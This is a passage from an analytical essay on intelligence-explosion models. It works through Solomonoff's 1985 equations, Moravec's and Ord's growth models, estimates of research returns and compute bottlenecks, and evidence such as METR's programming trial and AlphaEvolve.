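where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

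If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). When λ is 0.8, the growth rate rises by 23% if β is 0.5 and falls by 13% if β is 1. The returns parameter, λ divided by β, is 1.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and growth accelerates only when it is above 1.

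Thorstad's examples therefore show that β is above zero, which almost everyone accepts, but not that it is larger than λ. The evidence on β's size is inconclusive, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second requirement, that the share of research tasks only people can do must shrink quickly enough, and the outcome depends on whichever of the two conditions is weaker.

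The model also assumes that a million copies of an AI researcher work like a million researchers. One reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that copies share the same blind spots, so a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would produce groupthink. The reply was that copies could retrain and develop different ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Both points seem fair, and they change λ in opposite directions.

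Ord raises the more basic problem that the researchers in this model become more numerous but never more intelligent, so the model describes an explosion of labour. He treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued against the idea of a self-improving mind in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thought that no intelligence is truly general, since an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a person's for being a person. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. According to the summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet thought that the environment, not the brain, now limits human intelligence, and that civilisation has long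 been a self-improving system.

Chollet supported the point about generality with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is a very unusual selection from all possible problems, because it contains patterns.

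He explains this with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives about a 67% chance of heads. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than the fixed guess. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. No rule can do well on every conceivable sequence, but some do well on far more of those that occur. Similarly, people can work in places where an octopus can't, such as the Moon.

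The evidence about isolated children is also weaker than it looks. MIRI replies that human children have always grown up among people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them, but an engineer might be able to design one. Chalmers is willing to concede the point about surroundings entirely, because designers could give an AI a body and a society of other AIs, though this might need more resources.

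Chollet's claim about civilisation is harder to answer. If intelligence belongs mostly to a society with its tools and libraries, then one very clever machine adds a single member to a large system that has been improving for thousands of years. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, without any records of human games, it surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could play millions of games entirely inside a computer, whereas a new AI design has to be trained before anyone can tell whether it is any good.

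### Experiments, factories and time

Training takes time even when the designer is brilliant, and better chips need mines, power stations and factories. Thorstad argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. A machine that designed chips instantly would still have to wait for somebody to build a plant costing billions of dollars. Chips also face physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

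Ord expects that delays will end any period of accelerating growth. Some improvements to AI, such as changes to the software around a model, take seconds. Better training methods take months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick improvements will probably run out soon if nothing else changes. AI may greatly reduce the time the slower ones take, but not to zero.

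Ord considers it plausible that progress would begin at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI takes over the work. Once the delays can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential and finally level off. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data, and could lie well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

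Those who expect an explosion have two replies. First, Yudkowsky points out that an AI can start with improvements that need no factories, such as rewriting its own software or renting more computers, and may by then be clever enough to find a way round the next obstacle. Second, an intelligent system may look for ways past whatever is limiting it, whereas a reactor can't push out a control rod. These replies show how an AI might escape the delays, but they give little reason to expect that it would.

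The other reply seems stronger. Good's conclusion can be true even if growth stops accelerating. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, which would still produce a decade of progress every year. Limits on growth can refute Good only if they apply before machines have left people far behind, and showing that limits exist somewhere doesn't show that they apply that early.

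### "At double the cost"

Whether the limits come soon enough depends partly on how far ultraintelligence is from human level. Good's only argument about that distance is his claim, in reply to Bowden, that an ultraintelligent machine would probably cost only twice as much as a human-level one. Bowden had doubted that a human-level machine was worth building, and Good took this as a sign that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion.

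Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he didn't have to concede that much. Such a machine could work day and night, and engineers could copy what one machine had learned instead of educating each new one for twenty years. If copies were cheap, that alone would be a good reason to build it. But Good priced his machine per artificial neuron, so a second one would have cost as much as the first.

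Good's confidence about doubling is hard to justify from his own figures. At ten dollars a neuron, twice the money buys twice as many neurons. The whales he wondered about have three times as many as people, but show no obvious sign of being ultraintelligent. A comparison with chimpanzees supports him better. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people can do things that chimpanzees can't understand. But evolution also had millions of years to reorganise that brain, so size can't explain the whole difference.

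Chess gives a rough idea of how much doubling a computer's speed might help. By a common rule of thumb, it adds about 70 rating points to a chess program. A program that had been exactly as good as the world champion would then score about 60% in games between them, too small an edge to count as far surpassing the champion. To score 99%, it would need a lead of 800 points, which would take more than eleven doublings, or nearly 3,000 times the computing power. Better software can close the gap with much less computing power, but nobody can predict how much effort that software will take to develop.

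Good also assumed that intelligence could rise far above the human level. Chollet has since argued that it may not be able to. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where further work hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Towell thinks this argument is mostly wrong.

Hutter's own theory also gives intelligence an upper limit, an ideal agent that would need infinite computing power. He doubts that people are near the limit and knows of no good argument that they are, but he can't rule it out. How close people are to the limit may differ from one activity to another. An ordinary adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine could play it better, but machines now play chess much better than the world champion.

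Designing AI is probably more like chess than tic-tac-toe, since researchers still make large improvements every year. That supports Good's belief that machines could go far beyond people, but not his estimate that such a machine would cost only twice as much as a human-level one. If it costs a thousand times as much, Bowden's question about what a human-level machine is for matters again, because human-level machines would have to earn much of the money to build better ones.

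## The infinity point: Solomonoff's 1985 equations and milestones

Bowden saw no point in building a machine that was only as clever as a person. Solomonoff thought such a machine could join the research that makes computers cheaper, which would let its owners buy more machines like it. This would work even if none of the machines were cleverer than a person. He expected the first one to be very expensive to train, but engineers could then copy its memory into others for very little.

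Solomonoff expressed this loop as two equations and supplied prices to use in them, so readers can calculate a date from his figures and see what the equations predict with the prices and spending of the 2020s.

### Two equations

Solomonoff tracked two quantities over time. The first, c, is the size of the effective research community, which consists of human computer scientists and their machine equivalents. It starts at 1, representing the humans alone. He estimated that there were several thousand of these scientists at most, and used 10,000 in his calculations. The second, x, is the computing power a dollar buys, and it also starts at 1.

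The spending equation describes how money adds machines to the community:

dc/dt = Rx.

R is the yearly spending on AI computers. If R is 1 and prices stay the same, a year's spending buys machines equal to all the human computer scientists.

The cost equation describes how research makes computing cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The logarithm ln x goes up by ln 2, or about 0.693, whenever x doubles. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone double x every four years, so A = ln 2/4 = 0.1733. If machines double the size of the community, x doubles every two years.

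To combine the two, rewrite the cost equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the spending equation. Time drops out, leaving dx/dc = Ac/R. Adding this up from the starting point gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R),

and substituting that for x in the spending equation gives Solomonoff's result:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The square appears because the community grows while it works on costs. Once c is large, it grows by about Ac²/2 a year, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The time left before c becomes infinite is then about 2/(Ac), or 11.5/c years. That is six weeks when c is 100 and six minutes when c is a million.

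### How long it takes

When R is above about 0.087, which is half of A, the solution is

c = k tan(Akt/2 + arctan(1/k)), where k = √(2R/A − 1).

A tangent becomes infinite when its angle reaches a right angle, which happens after

T = (2/(Ak)) arctan k

years. With lower spending, a logarithm takes the place of the arctangent. If m = √(1 − 2R/A), then T = (1/(Am)) ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)).

| R | Years to infinity, as Solomonoff printed them | Exact solution |
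|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Solomonoff's times are all five to seven weeks too long, perhaps because he advanced the equations in small steps instead of solving them exactly. The error doesn't affect his argument.

Cutting spending a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime. When spending is already low, each tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time prices take to fall tenfold if they halve every four years.

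### The year 2036

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. If the price halves every four years, it falls about a thousandfold in forty years, to $10,000 in 2025. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million. He assumed spending of $10 million a year, so R is 0.1 and the infinity point comes about 11 years later, in 2036.

| c | Years after 2025 | Price of a brain-equivalent | Time for the price to halve |
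|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10,000 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | $2,800 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | $115 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | $1.15 | 15 days |

Machines take more than five years to match the humans, but the community then grows from ten times to a hundred times its original size in about a year. All of this costs only $109 million.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the equations implicitly start when near-human AI exists, since computers add little to the research community before then. The prediction is therefore that infinity will come in about 2036 if the software was ready by 2025, and that date has not yet arrived. An online edition of the essay gives later dates, partly because its transcriber started counting the eleven years only after the machines had matched the human community, whereas in the equations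 they match it halfway through that period.

Even without a literal infinity, Solomonoff thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He was less sure that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past reductions had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors and then integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to lower the cost by several more factors of ten, but beyond that he admitted to "a faith based on performance of the past". His equations require a further drop of nearly four factors of ten after 2025, with the last halvings only two weeks apart.

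He also added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. He may have set the price of a brain-equivalent 3 to 10 times too low, but the machine needed to match all computer scientists might also be smaller than he had assumed, by at least the same factor. He thought it better to have "two experts in the same head" than in the same room, because people exchange ideas very slowly through speech, whereas the parts of one machine could share everything. If brain-equivalents cost ten times as much, R falls to 0.01 and infinity moves to 2046. If a tenth as many are enough, it moves back to 2036. Growth models like the one Ord adapted usually assume the opposite.

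### The milestones

Solomonoff used a series of milestones to estimate when the loop would start. He expected Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, to take between 1 and 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 years much more likely. He called it the most critical bottleneck. Too few people were working on such theories, and graduate students were leaving for industry because of the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply many rules taken from human specialists.

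After that, he thought self-improvement and reading English might take as little as five or ten years, and a machine with human ability in several fields only a few years more. In the table, "a few" means three years, and the dates for the general theory are the range he thought more likely.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's likely date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the Dartmouth workshop | Held in 1956 | Reached before he wrote |
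| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1987–2010 | Not reached in a form that runs on real computers |
| C: a machine that usefully works on improving itself | 1992–2020 | Reached on a modest reading |
| D: a machine that reads almost any English text | 1992–2020 | Reached, a little late |
| E: near-human problem solving in several fields | 1995–2023 | Exceeded in mathematics, but not reached in open-ended science |
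| F: the capacity of the computer science community | 2005–2033 | Reached in hardware only |
| G: many times that capacity | About 2036 | Reached in hardware only |

Hutter's ideal agent, which grew out of Solomonoff's work on algorithmic probability, is the closest thing to Milestone B. It covers most of what Solomonoff asked for, but he also wanted methods of implementation, and no real computer could run the agent. None of the leading models came from this theory.

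So milestone D came first, without B. Solomonoff was right that the machine would have to learn how a word's meaning changes with its context, which he thought would be too arduous for people to program. He also expected a machine that could read the world's electronic databases to improve very rapidly at solving problems. He imagined a teacher starting with very simple sentences, as with a child, whereas developers train language models on text of every level. Present models also fall short of his definition because they absorb most of what they know during training, and a document they read later usually leaves no lasting change in the model.

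Solomonoff allowed that something "superficially like Milestone E" might appear without a general theory. He was thinking of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to run many expert systems on a very large computer. He doubted that this would be enough, because expert systems copy conscious reasoning and much of human thought is unconscious. That was a good objection to expert systems, but it doesn't apply to neural networks, which can learn to do things that no expert can put into words. Solomonoff was wrong to think that people needed the general theory before they could build such a learner.

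Milestone C is harder to score because "usefully" sets a low standard. Solomonoff noted that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's Eurisko could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Current agents do better, at least where a computer can score the improvement.

Milestone G would matter because people would have to absorb new technology so quickly. Solomonoff listed the products of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. Grace Solomonoff writes that as a student he had called for a conference on the possibilities and dangers of thinking machines, and nobody responded. By 1985 he hoped the machines themselves would help by explaining each new technology and predicting its social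 effects. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology the machines couldn't explain. He also saw a limit to the predictions, because publishing a forecast can change what people do, and in some cases no forecast would stay true once published.

### What a brain costs

Solomonoff's price of $10,000 for 2025 turned out to be almost exactly right on one good estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than thirty experts and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do whatever a human brain can do, given the right software. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 of these, so Carlsmith's figure costs

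16 × 10¹⁵ / (1.4 × 10¹²) = $11,400.

The agreement is luck. In 1985, $10 million bought about two thirds of a Cray X-MP, which performed 800 million operations per second. Solomonoff's guess therefore implied that the brain performs about half a billion operations per second. Carlsmith's figure is nearly two million times higher, and at Cray prices his brain would have cost $19 trillion. But the price of that much computing has since fallen to $11,400, halving about every 16 months instead of every four years as Solomonoff expected. Inflation and the switch from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers complicate this comparison, but their effects nearly cancel.

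Carlsmith's central figure is also very uncertain. He based much of his estimate on signals between neurons. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and modeling each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, including three by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulating the brain's physical workings at different levels of detail.

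| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Price in chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | $114 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | $11,400 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million |
| Simulating networks of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | $11 million |
| Simulating the neurons' electrical behaviour | 10²² | $114 billion |
| Simulating their chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | $114 trillion |

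Solomonoff needed a machine that could do a scientist's work, not a copy of a scientist's brain, so Carlsmith's range is the fairer test of his 1985 forecast. By that range, the forecast was within about a factor of a hundred in either direction. The prices exclude servers, buildings and electricity.

### An explosion that should have happened

Solomonoff's spending figure was much less accurate than his price. At $10,000 for each brain-equivalent, R = 1 means spending $100 million a year, so $100 billion a year means R = 1,000. His equations then reach infinity in 61 days. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $196 billion of spending on AI chips in 2025. If the equations had applied from that year, they would have reached infinity before the year ended.

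Counting chips leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about spending. By Epoch AI's figures, the AI chips sold in 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. Sixteen million would make the effective research community 1,600 times its original size, and the price of computing should have been halving about once a day. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, slightly slower than the average pace since 1985. Progress was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then much faster, but Epoch AI attributes the speedup to buyers switching to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

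Raising the estimate for a scientist's brain a hundredfold, to 10¹⁷ operations per second, doesn't remove the problem. With spending of $100 billion a year, the equations still reach infinity in 1.7 years.

A better explanation for the gap is that most AI chips answer customers' questions and do no research. But if only 1% of the chips sold in 2025 did research, the community would still be 17 times its original size, and prices would halve every three months. Research would have to receive just one ten-thousandth of $100 billion to match Solomonoff's $10 million a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on customers can explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

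The main fault is the premise that a brain's worth of computing is equivalent to a scientist. That is true only if somebody has written or trained software that can do a scientist's job, and by late 2026 the best models still failed at open-ended research. On Sandberg's reading, the period Solomonoff's equations describe has not yet begun.

Solomonoff's c is a sum, so it treats people and machines as interchangeable and leaves out any work that only people can do. On that assumption, even weak machine scientists should have started the process slowly. If each brain-equivalent did a thousandth of a scientist's work, spending $100 billion a year would be equivalent to R = 1, and infinity would take 4.5 years. But this calculation holds only if small contributions add up, and a thousand programs that write good code but can't recognise a hopeless hypothesis don't amount to one scientist who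 can.

The cost equation has a separate weakness, even when all the researchers are human. Sandberg suggests judging such models by how well they fit the past and present rather than by the infinities they predict. By his figures, the number of people in computer science grew about twentyfold between 1970 and 2010. If the rate of cost reduction had grown in proportion, the time for costs to halve should have dropped from four years to ten weeks. It didn't, probably because each improvement took more work than the last, an effect Solomonoff left out.

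He also assumed that money turns into working machines at once. That hardly matters at $10 million a year, but it does when the infinity point is 61 days away, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, the size of today's largest, takes about two years to build.

### When the software comes late

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, list Solomonoff among several people who made what they call the hardware argument. The argument is that computers as powerful as the brain will soon be cheap, and that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades. Critics usually dispute the claim about software.

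Sandberg describes their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They found that faster hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often produced bigger jumps. A billionfold increase in computing capacity since 1970 had brought a far smaller gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that AI depended on rare ideas that come one after another, each needing experiments before the next can follow, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand can do in ten.

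If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper until the software is ready. Its owners can then immediately run huge numbers of copies, and Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". The table shows the effect in Solomonoff's equations. It keeps his spending of $10 million a year and his four-year halving of hardware cost, and changes only the year in which near-human software is ready.

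| Software ready | Price of a brain-equivalent | Years from then to infinity | Infinity point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $320,000 | 27.6 | 2033 |
| 2025 | $10,000 | 11.0 | 2036 |
| 2045 | $310 | 2.7 | 2048 |
| 2065 | $10 | 0.5 | 2066 |

If the software arrives twenty years before 2025, the infinity point comes only three years earlier, and growth is gradual. If it arrives forty years after 2025, the infinity point follows within six months. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that software optimists should expect an early and fairly slow explosion, and pessimists a late and sudden one. A late, slow explosion is hard to defend. Sandberg thought a sudden one more dangerous because there would be little time to make the machines docile. He mentioned deliberately slowing the improvement of computers as a possible precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to.

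Their conclusion about an early AI now looks weaker than it did in 2010. Sandberg expected the first human-level AI to use nearly all the computing its builders could afford, leaving little for copies. But Carlsmith notes that training a system means running it a great many times, so making it takes far more computing than using it. If Grok 4's training took a hundred days, its computers ran at about 58,000 brain-equivalents on Carlsmith's central figure, nearly six times Solomonoff's whole community. Those computers were free for other work on the day training ended, so an AI built this way comes with an overhang however early it arrives.

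### More researchers or faster ones

Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion", in which faster computers make their designers think faster. He quotes Yudkowsky's short version from 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work and run on the computers they design, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and together the doublings take four years. Hutter calls this Solomonoff's law and considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He notes the oddity that if computer speed keeps doubling regularly in the AIs' own time, the regular pattern must break down in everyone else's, because the doubling becomes enormously faster.

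Solomonoff's equations are about the number of researchers, though, and Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff also described a "population explosion" of AI researchers. The difference between more researchers and faster ones matters if ideas have to come in sequence. A thousand scientists at normal speed may achieve little more in a year than a hundred would, for the reason Shulman and Sandberg give. One scientist who thinks a thousand times as fast can work through a thousand years of successive ideas in that year, unless the ideas need experiments that run at ordinary speed. Adding researchers is therefore less favourable to an explosion than speeding them up, and Solomonoff made the two look equally fast by assuming that progress is proportional to headcount.

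### Other models

Solomonoff seems to have produced the only formal model of the 1980s in which machines speed up their own improvement. Sandberg's 2010 survey, which ranges from economics to the growth of cities, cites no other from that decade. The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026 already included growth to infinity, and in 1979 Rein Taagepera linked population to technology and resources. Solomonoff's contribution was to replace people with machines, since a factory can make machines as fast as someone will pay for them.

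Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "singularity". He places Solomonoff's model under accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress, but not under the intelligence explosion, where he places Good. The machines in the model become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. In 2010 Sandberg still saw a "notable lack of models" of Good's process.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The coming technological singularity* appeared in 1993, did much to popularize the word "singularity". Vinge argued, without equations, that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will create still greater minds on a still shorter timescale. He based his date on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Sandberg shows that the missing equations matter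 because new technology might shorten each doubling in several ways, some of which lead to infinity and others only to very fast growth.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supplied a version. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power:

V = exp(W).

People add to knowledge at a steady rate of 1, and computers add to it in proportion to their power:

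dW/dt = 1 + V.

Together these give dV/dt = V + V². The squared term again makes V infinite at a finite date. Moravec's model leaves out money, so computing power goes straight into research, whereas Solomonoff's machines join the community only when somebody buys them.

Moravec thought his assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. He also tried weaker assumptions. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If it rises with the square of knowledge, perhaps because each computer improves and the number of computers also grows, growth again reaches infinity in a finite time.

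Four years later, Moravec (2003) found the exact dividing line in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He took a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to some power. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth. With an exponent even slightly above 1, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, though that date may be very distant. If the quantity starts by growing at Solomonoff's pace of one doubling in four years, it reaches infinity in about six years with an exponent of 2, in 58 years with 1.1, and in nearly six centuries with 1.01.

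An observer would have trouble telling growth with an exponent of 1.1 from ordinary exponential growth early enough. After eleven and a half years, the first has produced a 9.3-fold increase and the second a 7.4-fold increase. Chip prices that stay flat one year and halve the next would easily hide a difference of that size.

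## Whether AI is speeding up the making of AI

Moravec's dividing line depends on a single exponent. In Solomonoff's model, that exponent depends on how much extra researchers help and how quickly further progress gets harder. Economists have estimated both, and in 2026 outside evaluators spent eleven weeks inside a leading AI developer to find out how much AI had sped up its research. AI now does much of the work of making AI, and it has probably sped up progress at that company. But nobody has yet shown that each gain in speed produces a larger one, as the recursion assumption requires.

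### The condition for a runaway

In Solomonoff's cost equation, the growth rate of x, the computing power a dollar buys, is proportional to c, the effective research community. A more general version is

d(ln x)/dt = A c^λ x^(−β).

As in Ord's model, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress at half the pace once the price of computing has halved. Solomonoff assumed that λ was 1 and β was 0, so in his model researchers don't get in each other's way or run out of easy ideas.

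The spending equation, dc/dt = Rx, stays the same. Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

dx/dc = (A/R) c^λ x^(−β).

Multiplying both sides by x^β and adding up from the starting point gives

x^(1+β) = 1 + (A/R) × (1+β)/(1+λ) × (c^(1+λ) − 1).

Once c is large, x is roughly proportional to c^((1+λ)/(1+β)). The community grows at the rate Rx, so its growth rate is proportional to the same power of c. With Solomonoff's values the exponent is 2, which is the square in his result.

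By Moravec's rule, c reaches infinity at a finite date only if this exponent is above 1, which requires the returns parameter r, or λ divided by β, to be above 1 too. If r is exactly 1, growth settles into an ordinary exponential, and if r is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord's model has the same threshold, although it keeps the stock of computers fixed.

The table keeps λ at 1 and uses Solomonoff's figures for 2025, with spending of $10 million a year.

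| β | r | Years for the community to grow a hundredfold | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 10.9 | Infinite after 11 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | Infinite after 26 years |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | Doubles about every 5.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 81 | Keeps slowing down, never infinite |

A β of 0.5 moves the infinity point from 2036 to about 2051. More spending would bring the date forward, but it can't produce an infinity when r is 1 or less.

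### What chips and software suggest about r

If progress is steady while the number of researchers grows steadily, the extra researchers must be only offsetting the extra difficulty. In that case, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gathered the figures for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings, so r was about 5. Thorstad uses these figures as evidence of diminishing returns. Returns did diminish, but they were still well above the level required for a runaway.

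The figure is probably too high for this purpose. It is calculated as if researchers alone produced the progress, which also required increasingly expensive factories, and machines that replaced the researchers would still need those factories. Chips also improved unusually fast. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists found a β of about 3 when λ is 1, which makes r about a third.

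AI software matters more for an explosion that starts quickly, because changing it doesn't require a new factory. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, among them Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compared the growth in research effort with the fall in the computing needed for a given level of performance. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. The estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, and both are uncertain.

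In 2025, the best guess of Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They took into account that better software can make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous.

The outcome varies widely across that range. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, λ is 0.6, and software efficiency first doubles in two months. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes 26% less time than the last, and efficiency in the equations becomes infinite in eight months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and this takes two and a half years. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 87% longer than the last, and the first four take more than two years.

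Davidson and Houlden also assumed that returns would get worse as software approached its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The size of this burst matters more to Good's forecast than whether r stays above 1 forever.

### Whether researchers can do without more computers

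All these estimates come from periods when the researchers' computing power was also growing. If much of the progress came from that growth, the estimates overstate what additional researchers could achieve without more computing power.

Researchers cannot know whether a new way to train a model works until they train a model with it. A million AI researchers who share one data centre may therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this slows research depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. An elasticity of 0 means that research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road. With a high elasticity, thinking can replace most experiments.

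The table shows how much faster research goes if AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100 and computing power doesn't change. Researchers and computing power have equal weight at the start.

| σ | Speed with 100 times the researchers | Speed with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Below 1, there is a limit to what any number of researchers can achieve, so even a very favourable r in past data would not guarantee a runaway.

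Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, from the records of four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, and AI researchers could speed up progress without many more computers. Their second model accounts for experiments on leading AI systems getting bigger, so that a given amount of computing supports fewer of them, and there σ is close to zero. The same data therefore support opposite answers, and which one is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

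The evidence is mixed on whether better AI agents can make up for a shortage of computing power. Many improvements to training code can be tested in minutes on a small model, but small results don't always hold at full scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the record doesn't show that better agents can replace computers. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as other limits disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a condition about tasks that only people can do, but its model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Its two conditions could therefore both hold and progress could still stall for lack of chips.

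### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Programming is a large part of AI research, and the best-designed study of AI's effect on programming found that it made people slower. In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

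The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, AI increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the programmers already knew their projects very well. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the study, and AI likely helped most on those tasks.

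The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is the more lasting result. AI companies often ask their staff how much faster AI makes them, and the trial is a good reason not to accept the answers without checking them.

### AI that improves its own training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, met a stricter test of the loop, on a small scale, by improving the chips and code used to make AI. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Its method for scheduling computing jobs recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it also simplified a circuit for a future AI chip.

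Gemini therefore helped to train later versions of Gemini, which is the kind of process Good described. But the gain was only 1%, and it would take about seventy improvements of that size to double the speed of training. Nothing in the result suggests that each improvement makes the next easier to find.

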